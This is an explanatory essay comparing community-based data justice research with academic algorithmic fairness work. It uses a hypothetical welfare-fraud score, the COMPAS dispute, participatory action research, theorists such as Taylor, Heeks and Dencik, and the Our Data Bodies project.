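# Data justice: how community-based research on data-driven systems differs from academic work on algorithmic fairness

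## Fairness metrics and community-based research: the background

Data justice is a framework for judging the collection and use of data by standards of social justice, including who holds power over the data. Algorithmic fairness is a field of academic research, rooted in computer science and statistics, that mostly studies whether a model's errors or decisions fall equally on different groups. Both deal with data-driven systems, which use records about people to sort them, watch them or make decisions about them, with or without machine learning. People working in the two traditions can study the same system and report different problems, largely because they started from different questions.

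In a hypothetical city, the welfare office has too few investigators to check every application for housing benefit, so it buys software that scores applicants on how likely their form is to contain a false statement. The score is based on earlier claims, changes of address, unpaid water bills and contacts with the police. Applicants who score above a cutoff get a home visit and wait weeks longer for their money.

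A statistician who looks at this system will probably ask whether it makes mistakes equally often among different groups, such as residents of the city's two districts, Eastside and Westside. She can measure this if the city gives her the results. A tenant in Eastside may ask why the welfare office has her water bills at all, and who agreed to that. Suppose she has stopped asking the water company for a payment plan because she has heard that debts count against people who claim benefit. This harms her even if the software never flags her. It is a harm of collection, meaning harm that comes from gathering, keeping or sharing data, whether or not any model makes an error.

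### Counting the errors

Researchers approach the statistician's question with a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. A true positive is an applicant whom the software flags and whose form contains a false statement. A false positive is an honest applicant whom the software flags. A false negative is an applicant whose false statement the software misses, and a true negative is an honest applicant whom it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 people apply in each district, and the city eventually learns which of the 200 forms contain false statements.

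| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, form false) | 16 | 9 |
| False positives (flagged, form honest) | 16 | 9 |
| False negatives (not flagged, form false) | 4 | 1 |
| True negatives (not flagged, form honest) | 64 | 81 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property a model tries to predict. It is 20% in Eastside and 10% in Westside. A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. These eight counts are enough to compute several such metrics.

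| Measure | Calculation | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | all flagged ÷ everyone | 32% | 18% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all honest applicants | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% | 9 ÷ 90 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flagged | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% | 9 ÷ 18 = 50% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone | 16% | 9% |

Statistical parity requires the software to flag equal shares of each group, and it clearly fails here. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those the software should not flag. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. The false positive share has the same numerator as both rates but divides by the whole group, so it comes closest to what a neighborhood association would count, which is how many of its people were visited for no reason.

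The company that sold the software could truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in Eastside and Westside, and an honest applicant from Eastside could reply, just as truthfully, that she is twice as likely as one from Westside to get a needless visit.

Unlike the city in this example, a real welfare office does not learn the truth about everyone. It investigates the people it flags and pays the rest, so the two lower rows of the matrix usually stay blank. It can still calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share. It cannot calculate the false positive rate without also investigating a random sample of unflagged applicants, because that rate depends on how many honest people were not flagged. The matrix also leaves out people who gave up on applying.

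### The COMPAS dispute and the field that grew from it

Workshops on fairness in machine learning had been running since 2014, but the argument that made the subject famous began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that courts and jails in several US states used to estimate how likely a defendant was to offend again. Reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that they matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending, and for most of the analysis counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The false positive rate, meaning the share of defendants not arrested again whom the score had marked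 as higher risk, was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) summarizes its reply: among people labeled higher-risk, about the same proportion were arrested again whatever their race, so the false discovery rates were roughly equal. The disagreement was much the same as the one between the software company and the Eastside applicant in the invented city. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that tuning the score could not settle it. When base rates differ, a score whose flags are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal false positive or false negative rates, and the base rate in the Broward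 data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These are base rates of arrest, which depend on where police are looking as well as on what people do, and neither ProPublica's metric nor Northpointe's can separate the two.

Many researchers then tried to work out which definition was right or how to reconcile them, while others questioned the exercise. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) connects each definition to somebody's position. People under arrest have a strong interest in a low and equal false positive rate, while the vendor defended scores that mean the same thing for every race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) is more skeptical, and treats the impossibility proofs as showing mainly that several flawed criteria conflict, which would be a much smaller discovery than a limit on fair prediction itself. Some of the doubts about metrics came from within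 the field. Chouldechova herself had cautioned that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The field's main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces it from a 2014 workshop on machine learning models to a standalone conference in 2018, whose scope has since widened to law, philosophy and governance. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) coded the papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic and method, and found that 69% dealt with fairness. Most of those examined differences in outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Researchers also relied on a handful of public datasets. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 17.3% used the COMPAS data, while only 23 papers in the whole collection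 gathered original data.

In the same count, 32.9% of papers used qualitative empirical methods such as interviews and 18.9% used quantitative empirical ones, which makes it hard to describe early FAccT as purely statistical. When Laufer and colleagues asked the community what was missing, some respondents named the structural side of justice, including the role of power and capitalism. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey is evidence that some people in the field had this complaint, but weak evidence of how common it was.

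By 2026 that complaint had a place in the program. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 submissions and accepted 325, and authors chose a primary focus area for each paper. Evaluations had the most papers, with 115, followed by experiences and interactions with 78. Power and practice, which covers work on power relations around data that draws on history, anthropology and sociology, had 40. The evaluation area also includes qualitative audits, and work using participatory methods belongs under experiences, so these counts don't show how papers divided between metrics and critique. The FAccT call for papers listed "resistance, refusal, and contestation of computational systems" as a topic alongside algorithmic fairness and bias. A separate strand of the conference, CRAFT, invites sessions from organizers and people the technology directly affects, and requires no institutional affiliation (FAccT,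 2026).

Recent papers show the same spread. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still works with group rates, using blind review at a conference as its example. Reviewers give equal opportunity if good papers from Germany and the United Kingdom have the same chance of acceptance, and equal treatment if they cannot tell where a paper came from. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) looks for unfairness in the whole process around the model rather than in the model itself. People who tried the method in focus groups liked this wider scope but insisted that nobody can interpret fairness apart from the legal and social setting of the process. *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology* (2025) goes further in a project on school attendance boundaries, which keeps the principles of algorithmic fairness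 and adds commitments from data justice: families can see which factors the boundary-drawing algorithm weighs, and their preferences go into the alternatives it produces.

Community-based research and academic work on algorithmic fairness overlap. Journalists produced the best-known fairness statistic, and the leading fairness conference publishes fieldwork. The two kinds of research differ in their methods and in the questions each method makes it easy to ask.

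### Participatory action research

In participatory action research, the people affected by an issue help set the questions, gather and interpret the evidence, and act on it. Practitioners treat it as an overall approach to research, in which a group may use interviews, maps, surveys or any other suitable method.

A project there would start with a meeting of tenants, before anyone had decided to study error rates. Participatory Methods' *Participatory Action Research* recommends that the outside researcher keep the first question open so that the group can make it its own. The tenants might care less about the accuracy of the score than about the water bills, or about how to pay rent during the extra weeks of waiting. This starting point distinguishes the project from a study with a friendly advisory board. A university team that writes its own questionnaire and later invites residents to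 discuss the results uses a participatory technique for only one stage. Vincent, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping key issues and useful theory*, reserve the name participatory action research for work that involves the people affected throughout.

The tenants then decide what would count as evidence and collect it. They might interview neighbors, gather letters from the welfare office, and request their own files. The professional researcher becomes a facilitator, who may well teach interviewing or explain what a false discovery rate is.

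The group also does the next step, interpretation. Tenants comparing forty letters may notice that the long delays tend to follow a change of address, and they may know, as an analyst would not, that one landlord moves people between flats every few months. Participatory Methods holds that analysis by people with experience of the problem makes findings more valid. That is plausible in a case like the landlord's, but less obvious where the group has a grievance and expects a certain answer. Vincent and colleagues note that practitioners have had to answer early methodological criticisms, including criticism about objectivity.

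Community-based research raises the question of who owns the results. Orlando Fals Borda, the Colombian sociologist who named the approach, told researchers in a 1995 speech not to monopolize their knowledge, and to share results in a form that people could understand and even enjoy. Ownership matters even more in research on data systems, because a study of how institutions collect records about tenants creates new records about tenants. The group would need to decide early who keeps the recordings and whether a participant can withdraw hers.

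The last step is action, such as publishing a guide to contesting a flag or demanding that the office stop using water bills. The group then looks at how the action went and begins another round. *Participatory action research* (Cornish, Breton and colleagues, 2023) divides a project into six building blocks. The first two, building relationships and establishing working practices, come before any research in the ordinary sense. This is a poor fit for the many universities and funders that want a fixed question and a timetable at the outset. *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology*, which describes the school boundary work, also warns that such research burdens marginalized groups, who give up evenings for it.

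The approach has more than one origin. In the United States in the 1940s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed "action research", a repeating cycle of planning, acting and examining the results. In Brazil, the educator Paulo Freire taught poor adults to read at a time when only literate people could vote, and his classes also discussed power and injustice. Fals Borda drew on Freire when he developed participatory action research with peasant movements in Colombia. *Participatory action research* (Wakeford and Sanchez Rodriguez, 2018) reproduces the principles from an international meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, in the late 1970s. One is that the community itself defines, analyzes and solves the problem. Another is that the researcher should be committed rather than detached, which differs sharply from how statisticians usually see their role.

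Some AI researchers have now adopted community-based research. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) uses it to propose a way to check language models against the values of people who practice restorative and transformative justice, which put repair before punishment.

### Organizing and consultation

Community organizing means building a lasting group of affected people who can make demands of institutions and win them. It overlaps with participatory action research, and Vincent and colleagues trace one line of participatory methods back to community organizing in the global North. But the two produce different things, so research can end with a good report that no one is able to act on, and organizers can win a campaign without finding out anything new.

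Consultation differs from community organizing, although officials and researchers often describe them in similar words. Suppose the invented city signs its software contract in March and holds two public meetings in May. The welfare office picks the dates, writes the agenda and decides afterwards what to do with the comments. Residents may get a detail changed, but they have no standing once the meetings end. An organized tenants' association would still be active in June. It chooses its own demand, works out who has the authority to grant it (perhaps the council rather than the welfare office), and brings pressure through its members, the press or the courts until it gets an answer.

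In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a former US federal official, ranked forms of participation on a ladder. Informing and consulting people are on its token rungs, and citizen control is at the top. A later distinction is between "invited" spaces, which experts design and manage, and "claimed" spaces, which the people affected create and lead. It helps explain why a resident might refuse to attend a meeting about a system she cares about deeply, since her attendance would let the institution report that it had listened. Vincent and colleagues call this danger co-optation, which means drawing people into somebody else's agenda under the guise of seeking their contribution. Dudy and colleagues use the phrase "participation washing" for a related problem in AI design.

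### What each method can establish

A confusion matrix is valuable because it can establish rates and compare them. An Eastside tenant cannot discover from her own experience that honest people in her district are twice as likely to be flagged as honest people in Westside. A hundred interviews would not reliably show this either, since people with bad experiences are more likely to come forward. ProPublica needed thousands of records to show the disparity it reported. When a city denies that a difference exists, such a count may be the only evidence that will persuade it to act.

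The count depends on what the institution chose to record. It needs an outcome that somebody has checked and group labels, which in Broward County were the race categories that the sheriff's office had assigned. It also takes the purpose of the system as given. If the city adjusted its cutoffs until the false positive rates matched at 20%, the software would pass that test, but the change would send more visits to honest people in Westside and leave the water bills in the file.

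Interviews and group analysis can establish what a system does to the people in it, and often how. A tenant can describe the payment plan that she never asked for. Several tenants together can trace a record from the water company to the welfare office and from there to a home visit, and one well-documented case proves that this mechanism exists. These methods cannot show how often it happens across the city. Dudy and colleagues met the same limit in a far more comfortable setting, when they asked FAccT's own community to propose and vote on statements about the conference's future. They drew 4,531 votes and 128 participants, about 6.5% of the members of the conference's main online channel, and reported that they could not tell how well those people represented the rest.

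Participatory work also produces demands, such as "Stop using our water bills." Unlike findings, demands are neither true nor false, but evidence can still strengthen or weaken the case for them. Once somebody thought to ask, a statistician could test in an afternoon whether the score would be just as accurate without the bills. If it were, the city would lose its main argument for keeping them. If accuracy fell sharply, the tenants would have to argue that some checks are not worth the burden they place on the people checked.

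## What data justice means and how it departs from fairness

A tenant can accept that the welfare office's score is accurate and still object to having her water bills in its files. Data justice theorists try to explain what kind of objection this is and when an institution should yield to it. Several theories appeared in the mid-2010s, from people working on quite different problems. Some were development researchers who had watched phone companies become a source of statistics on poor countries. Others were media scholars reacting to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance, and one ran planning at a university in Utah. They agree that power over data is a matter of justice. In *Data justice*, a short history of the idea, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) call the concept otherwise unsettled.

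### Taylor's three pillars

Linnet Taylor, who works on data ethics and law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, published her data justice framework in 2017. She trained in development studies, where many scholars welcomed the spread of mobile phones because it let them count people whom governments had overlooked. Someone with no birth certificate, land title or bank account has much to gain from being counted. Researchers who studied surveillance, mostly in rich countries, warned that whoever holds such data gains power over the people in it. In an interview published as *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), Taylor says the two groups were not speaking to each other, and that she developed data justice to bring both views into one discussion of datafication. Datafication means turning people's lives and places into data that institutions can store and act on.

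Her framework has three pillars, each pairing a freedom to have something with a freedom from it. Under *visibility*, people should appear in data when this is reasonable under the social contract and benefits them, but companies should not be able to make them visible just because their data is worth money. Under *engagement with technology*, people should have more equal access to digital tools and the freedom to do without them. Taylor's example is a school or police force that insists on WhatsApp. A parent has to deal with the school, so doing so should not require her to give her data to a company. *Nondiscrimination* has a slightly different pairing. Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019) quotes Taylor on the need for both protection from data-driven discrimination and the ability to challenge it. De Souza and Martin (2021) restate all three pillars as dimensions of freedom.

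Suppose the mobile operator in the invented city gives the transport department a year of location records. Each record holds a phone's identifier, a time, and the mast that carried its signal. The department uses the records to plan night buses. A year later it matches the records against ticket sales, and software flags phones that seem to have traveled on a bus without a ticket. The phones' owners receive fines.

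| Pillar | Freedom to | Freedom from | What a fairness metric registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Appear on the map that decides where buses run | Having the department know about clinic visits | Nothing |
| Engagement with technology | Use the phone-based service on equal terms | Needing a phone to travel at all | Nothing |
| Nondiscrimination | Challenge a flag | Being flagged wrongly more often because of one's district | The difference in wrongful flags |

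A cleaner in Eastside who shares a phone with her sister may be missing from the night map, so the bus may never come to her street. Her neighbor's data reveals too much about him, because his trace shows a clinic visit every Tuesday. If the department then moves all ticket sales to an app, neither can travel without producing more records.

The nondiscrimination pillar would be the most familiar to a statistician. Suppose each district has 500 passengers who always pay, and the software flags 50 of them in Eastside and 25 in Westside, giving false positive rates of 10% and 5%. The department could adjust the software until both rates were 5%, but that would address only half of this pillar. The other half is passengers' ability to challenge a fine, which depends on whether anyone tells them where the accusation came from. The department would also still have the clinic visits on file. With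 a separate survey for comparison, a statistician could estimate what share of each district's night workers the records cover. That would measure gaps in the data rather than a model's decisions or errors, and it would not account for people who never wanted to be in the data.

Accuracy matters to Taylor. She asks whether analysts who claimed to read poverty from purchases of phone credit, and gender from mobile traces, ever checked their guesses against the truth, as any statistician would. But she also describes a case in which checking doesn't help, where researchers tried to identify undocumented workers from their phone traces. Each correct identification counts as a success in a confusion matrix, but as Taylor points out, most of what happens to undocumented people once somebody identifies them does them no good.

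### Johnson on how records are made

Jeffrey Alan Johnson looked at an earlier stage, when somebody decides what a record can contain. In *How data does political things* (2015), he argues that data is itself a form of politics. It distributes goods, since population figures determine where public services go and crime figures guide policing. It also gives some people control over others. A theory of what he calls information justice would have to cover both distribution and control.

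Johnson's central idea is the "translation regime", the mix of technical rules and social habits that turns a complicated reality into one definite entry. A database designer can let a gender field accept two values, several dozen, or free text, and technical constraints barely limit the choice. In Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, Johnson reports that Utah's higher education system dropped the value "Unspecified" in 2012 to match a federal reporting standard. A planner who reads "Unspecified" as missing data, when some students meant it as a description of themselves, may build too few unisex restrooms.

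In the 1990s, India's government began to digitize land records, partly to protect citizens against corrupt officials. The system accepted a single official register as proof of a claim. It could not easily search the informal documents that supported other claims, and it was designed for individual owners in a region where some communities held land in common. People from the lowest classes lost historic tenancies to groups who could better support their claims in the form the system required.

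A bank could later train a lending model on those land records and make its error rates equal across castes. An error would mean a departure from the records, so a family that lost its tenancy during digitization would count as correctly classified when the model marked it as landless. This is probably the most serious problem that Johnson's account raises for fairness metrics, because the model would pass the fairness test and nobody could find the fault by examining the model.

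Johnson does not think that data systems are unjust by nature, and he suggests that designers should routinely consult the people a system acts on, as they already consult the managers who read its reports. He also gives a commercial reason, citing inBloom, a company that stored and combined school records from across the United States. It closed in 2014 after several states withdrew over student privacy. The collection itself alarmed its critics. Johnson's worry about official records still applies, and *Open data meets data justice* (2026) reports that many government open data projects still fail to deliver the transparency and participation they promise.

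### Heeks and Renken's types of justice

In 2016, Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken, development researchers in Manchester, asked what people meant when they called a use of data unjust. *Data Justice For Development* identifies three mainstream answers, which Heeks explains in a blog post. *Instrumental* data justice concerns the purposes for which people use data, and treats owning or handling data as neutral. *Procedural* data justice concerns how data is handled, and requires citizens to consent to the way institutions process data about them. *Distributive* data justice concerns who has what data. One version, *rights-based* data justice, lists rights to privacy, access, control and representation.

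The use of the water bills is open to several of these objections. The procedural objection is that the tenant never consented, and the distributive objection is that the office can see her bills but she cannot see her score. If the office used the bills to offer her a payment plan, there would be little instrumental objection, but the procedural objection would remain.

Heeks and Renken found all the mainstream answers incomplete. One criticism follows the economist Amartya Sen, who judged social arrangements by what people are able to do and be. A tenant gains very little from a legal right to see her file if she has no time to do so and no one to explain its codes. A second, structural criticism is that social position partly determines who has data and who benefits from it, so a fair procedure in an unequal city may keep producing unequal results. Heeks and Renken argue that the structural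 view should be the foundation for the rest. Heeks's follow-up paper, *A Structural Model and Manifesto for Data Justice for International Development*, develops this view in terms of both "power over" people and people's "power to" act.

In a later framework, which Heeks wrote with Satyarupa Shekhar for fieldwork in poor urban communities, distribution is no longer a separate type. The Global Development Institute describes it as an overarching dimension that applies to each of the others, so a researcher can ask how equally consent, privacy or the benefits of using data are spread. A fairness metric fits fairly easily into the distributive side of the instrumental dimension, because it measures how equally a system spreads one kind of result. It does not measure procedure, rights or structure.

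### Structural inequality and Fraser's three questions

Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré, who ran the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, start from the conclusion Heeks and Renken reached. After the Snowden leaks, public argument mostly set security against privacy, as if mass data collection threatened everyone in the same way. In *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues use the term for analysis that focuses on structural inequality, meaning the lasting differences in wealth, standing and power that decide how a new system affects different people. For example, a welfare score affects only people who apply for welfare. On this view, researchers should study the history between the welfare office and Eastside before they turn to the software.

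Dencik organizes the disagreements that follow using a framework from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. In an ordinary dispute about justice, the parties disagree about the answer but agree on what kind of question they are answering. Fraser called a dispute "abnormal" when they don't agree even on that, and she identified three things they may disagree about: what justice concerns, who is entitled to it, and how to decide. Her main example was globalization, and Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero argue that datafication unsettles all three in a similar way.

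In the invented city, the software company would say that the dispute is about accuracy, concerns the people who applied, and should be resolved by technical staff through testing. The tenants might say that it is about whether the city has a right to their household records. They would count people who were too worried to apply among those affected, and they would want the council to vote. Measuring error rates could not settle this, because the two sides would not agree on which error rate mattered, or whether any did. Dencik complains that in much computational work on fairness, engineers have settled the "what" and the "how" themselves, with little thought for the "who".

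Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, also argues that the most common remedies treat collective harms as individual ones. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives rights to each "data subject" and relies heavily on consent. Corporate ethics codes tend to address the individual practitioner, who works through a checklist without asking whether the product should exist. Companies have also removed ethics teams and advisory boards that conflicted with their market interests. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by risk and addresses the risks through impact assessments and less biased algorithms, an approach that also helps build a European market for AI. People can comply fully with any of these remedies without changing the relation between the institution and the affected group.

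The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, whom Dencik draws on, argues that data about one person is useful mainly because it helps institutions predict things about others. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants agree to let the welfare office study their phone records, and the software learns from those records that people who move often are more likely to make a false statement. The office already knows everyone's past addresses, so it can now raise the scores of frequent movers among the 40 who refused. Refusing did not protect them, even though the office respected every applicant's choice. Viljoen concludes that people need democratic control over what institutions collect, in addition to personal control over their own files.

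Dencik's preferred examples of collective control include the works councils of Germany and Sweden, which are better placed than individual employees to limit monitoring at work. The evidence for the wider argument is thinner, because Dencik describes general tendencies, mostly in Europe, and does not measure how often individual remedies fail. One case in the article counts against this argument. Dutch campaigners won a court case against SyRI, a data-driven system used in welfare, by arguing that it infringed human rights. An individual right can evidently protect a large group when an organization has the money and lawyers to use it.

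### The case against fairness as a goal

In *Where fairness fails*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) argues that work on fair algorithms has copied three weaknesses of American antidiscrimination law. First, the law looks for discrete bad actors, such as a prejudiced manager, and researchers look for biased datasets in the same way. Second, it tends to consider race or sex one at a time, and to study disadvantage but not advantage. Third, it concentrates on a limited set of goods, such as jobs, that someone can hand out more evenly.

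Statisticians can partly meet the second point by calculating a separate false positive rate for Black women, if the data includes enough of them. It is harder to see what they could do about the third. A system that leads caseworkers to see every applicant from Eastside as a suspect changes how people regard one another, and redistributing home visits does not undo that. Hoffmann warns that data justice itself could end up with "little more than a set of reactionary technical solutions".

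Andrew Selbst and four co-authors, some of them computer scientists, made a related criticism in a 2019 paper on fairness and abstraction. Programmers have good reason to abstract, since a component that doesn't depend on its surroundings can be reused anywhere. But Selbst and his co-authors argued that fairness is a property of the surroundings as well as the software. A designer who measures only the welfare score leaves out the caseworker, who may follow the score in Eastside and overrule it in Westside. Software that was fair in one city may not be fair in another where people move for different reasons. A formula cannot capture everything people mean by fairness, including the chance to contest a decision. Installing the software also changes the office that uses it, perhaps because experienced investigators leave. Sometimes the best response to a problem doesn't involve software.

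Measuring errors may still be useful, and Selbst and his co-authors wanted designers to draw a wider boundary around what they study. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) propose giving up fairness as the goal. They examine the three main standards of fair machine learning: anti-classification, which keeps traits such as race out of the decision; classification parity, which equalizes a measure of error across groups; and calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. They argue that machine learning reproduces and amplifies structural inequality, and that these corrections always fall short because they rest on "algorithmic idealism".

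Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, argue at book length for replacing fairness with repair and redress. In the invented city, a fairness project might equalize false positive rates starting next month. Researchers working on repair would begin with the honest applicants whose money arrived weeks late in earlier years, and ask what the city owes them. They might also use the old scores to find the streets where needless visits were most common.

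This is attractive when the harm is recent and the people harmed are listed by name. For harms that go back generations, someone has to decide who is owed what, and an algorithm for repair would need its own rules for sorting people into groups. The law may also be an obstacle, at least in the United States. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that removing features that cause bias is usually ordinary nondiscrimination, and so need not meet the strict conditions that courts set for affirmative action. That defense applies to much of the technical work that Davis and Williams criticize, but it would be much weaker for a program that deliberately favored an injured group.

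### What defenders of metrics can reply

Davis and Williams say that fairness efforts have so far been unsuccessful, but whether that is true depends on what the efforts were meant to achieve. Equalizing error rates has not ended inequality, but ProPublica's count of false positives turned a suspicion about COMPAS into a claim that its vendor had to answer. Structural accounts also need such counts. To know whether a system's burdens fall mainly on poor neighborhoods, for example, someone has to count where they fall.

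Counts also matter in US courts, where disparate-impact rules can make a practice unlawful because of its effects on a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Comparing rates is the natural way to show such effects. The federal government has recently weakened this legal route. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its civil rights regulations to carry out an executive order issued that April, and Banks (2026) writes that the administration has also moved to erase data needed to detect and remedy discrimination. These moves make it harder to treat metrics as a harmless substitute for politics, since officials rarely remove evidence unless it threatens someone. They also show how much a metric depends on the laws and agencies behind it, as structural critics have long argued.

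A metric also lets people compare the software with whatever it replaced. Suppose caseworkers used to choose whom to visit at home, and visited 30% of honest applicants in Eastside and 10% in Westside. With the software, the rates are 20% and 10%. These are still unequal, but a campaign that replaced the software with the old method would leave honest people in Eastside worse off. Critics who look only at the software could miss this. The comparison is possible only if the city checked random samples of applicants in both periods. It also assumes that the old method is the real alternative, when tenants might prefer far fewer visits, whoever chooses them.

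Defenders can also deny that fairness and justice are rivals. In *AI Fairness* (2025), the philosopher Derek Leben bases his measures on John Rawls's theory of justice. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, he starts from principles of autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact, and derives requirements to meet a minimum level of accuracy, ignore irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. His approach answers critics who think fairness metrics have no theory behind them. It is less likely to satisfy Dencik, who takes up the philosopher Gerald Cohen's complaint that Rawls confined justice to the rules of public institutions and neglected how people treat each other elsewhere.

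Another criticism of data justice is that it is vague. If an auditor reports a false positive rate of 20%, another auditor can check it. Taylor's visibility pillar permits data collection that is "reasonable under the social contract", but two people who both accept the pillar could disagree about the phone records and find no fact that would settle the matter. An institution can exploit this vagueness by announcing a commitment to data justice that no one can show it has broken. The teaching notes to Heeks and Renken's paper include a question for students about whether justice has practical value here or is "just an idea for armchair philosophers".

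The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to fairness. Each fairness metric is precise, but the choice among them isn't, and the COMPAS dispute continued after everyone had the numbers. Parts of data justice are also easy to test once they are written down. A researcher can find out whether passengers received notice, whether anyone can travel without a phone, how many people asked for their file, and how many got it. Researchers can't test how much these things should count against cheaper buses, just as they can't test whether a 5-point gap in error rates is too wide.

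### Disagreements among advocates of data justice

People who use the term "data justice" disagree about whether data systems can be just. Dencik and colleagues describe one camp that treats data justice as an ideal and looks for reforms that would bring particular systems closer to it. Another camp suspects that the phrase is close to an oxymoron while so much of the economy runs on unequal control of data, and that aiming for "just data" would legitimize arrangements that should end. This camp uses data justice as a form of criticism, which abolitionists take furthest. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles community group, uses a framework it calls "algorithmic ecology" to shift attention from the algorithm to the institutions around it, with the aim of dismantling those that cause the harm.

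In the invented city, a reformer would bargain to have the water bills removed, and an abolitionist would expect the office to replace them with something else. Either could be right, depending on whether the office wanted the bills specifically or any grounds for suspicion. People can refuse to give data without first settling that question. Matias and co-authors describe refusal from the standpoint of those who refuse, rather than the institutions that want their compliance, and treat many scattered tactics as one repertoire.

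People within each of these camps disagree about individual and collective rights. Taylor's pillars mostly describe what a person should be able to do, and she regards data protection law as a central tool, although she also says that it helps build markets. Trade unions have campaigned for workers' data rights, and Dencik reports that many now put more effort into organizing. The two approaches are easier to combine than the theory suggests. A works council bargains better when its members have a legal right to see the data their employer holds, and that right is more useful when many people exercise it at about the same time and compare the results.

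Scholars also argue about whose experience the theories describe. *Advancing data justice research and practice* (2025) calls the first wave of scholarship predominantly Anglo-European in how it framed problems and possible responses. That criticism fits the work that grew out of the Snowden leaks better than it fits the work of Taylor, Heeks and Renken, who helped to found the field with poorer countries in mind. Dencik and colleagues themselves wanted to get away from a debate centered on the United States. Their special issue includes a study by Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das of Aadhaar, India's biometric population database, based partly on interviews with people who depend on subsidized food. The state had presented the database as a way to make anti-poverty programs work better. Masiero and Das found legal, design-related and informational injustices that had not existed before the programs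 adopted it.

Taylor argues for a global approach on practical grounds, because phone and internet data cross borders and enter a worldwide market, while the laws that govern them mostly apply within a single country. She would rather find out what people in different regions object to and then look for common ground than begin with a universal list of rights.

Akbari (2025), in *The politics of data justice*, doubts that the usual remedies carry over to authoritarian states. Many proposals rely on participation and assume that people can either leave a system or speak up within it. Under an authoritarian government, they may be able to do neither safely. Tenants can safely meet about the welfare score, for example, only if their names on the attendance sheet won't be used as another input. Akbari adds that datafication also affects the people expected to make these choices, since treating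 them as less than human is part of how it works.

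## Our Data Bodies: residents' accounts of data collection in three US cities

Our Data Bodies is a group of organizers and researchers who asked people in poor neighborhoods of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles what happens to them when institutions collect their data. The group did not focus on one piece of software. A woman who receives food assistance, rents an apartment and has a brother on parole may deal with four or five data-driven systems in a month, and she probably can't tell which of them use a model. An interviewer can ask her about each system, while a statistician who audits error rates usually has access to only one.

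### The team, the money and the interviews

In June 2015 New America (2015), a think tank in Washington, announced that it, a team of academics and three community organizations had won a grant of more than $700,000 for a three-year study called "Between Resignation and Resilience". The principal investigators were Virginia Eubanks of the University at Albany, Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who was about to join the London School of Economics, and Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. The local partners were the Center for Community Transitions in Charlotte, Allied Media Projects in Detroit, and the Los Angeles Community Action Network with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. The project team planned participatory research in the three cities and a national survey of low-income adults.

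The grant came from the Digital Trust Foundation, which Facebook set up after losing a class action lawsuit, according to LSE. ConnectSafely reported at the time that it was about half of the $1.4 million the foundation gave to five research groups. The other groups' subjects included rural Appalachia and low-wage workers in farming, retail and manufacturing. Facebook's advertising is still one of the seven practices that the later survey covers.

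Three organizers, Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, Tawana Petty in Detroit and Mariella Saba in Los Angeles, coordinated the project with two academics, Gangadharan and Eubanks. The applicants had chosen the title, the cities and the main methods before the grant arrived, which is normal for funded research but limited how much residents could decide. The organizers seem to have gained influence as the work went on. The interim report lists all three before the academics, which is unusual in a university publication but only weak evidence about who made the decisions.

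*Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 the team had completed nearly 135 in-depth interviews with residents of what it calls the three cities' most historically marginalized neighborhoods. The research looked at who residents have to give information to, including public assistance offices, landlords, and the agencies that deal with people returning from prison. The team looked for patterns in the residents' stories and combined this analysis with workshops and community gatherings.

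*Tracked & Targeted* (Gangadharan, Arberry and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the group, describes a similar analysis in more detail. The researchers went through transcripts, notes and memos written after each interview, then met to discuss where the accounts agreed and differed. They report themes, but not how many people raised each one.

### Data in exchange for basic needs

Petty and colleagues say their interviewees were "forced to trade away their data to attain basic human needs". People can normally refuse a trade, but someone applying for food assistance can keep her information private only by going without the food. Her signature on the consent form is therefore weak evidence that she agrees.

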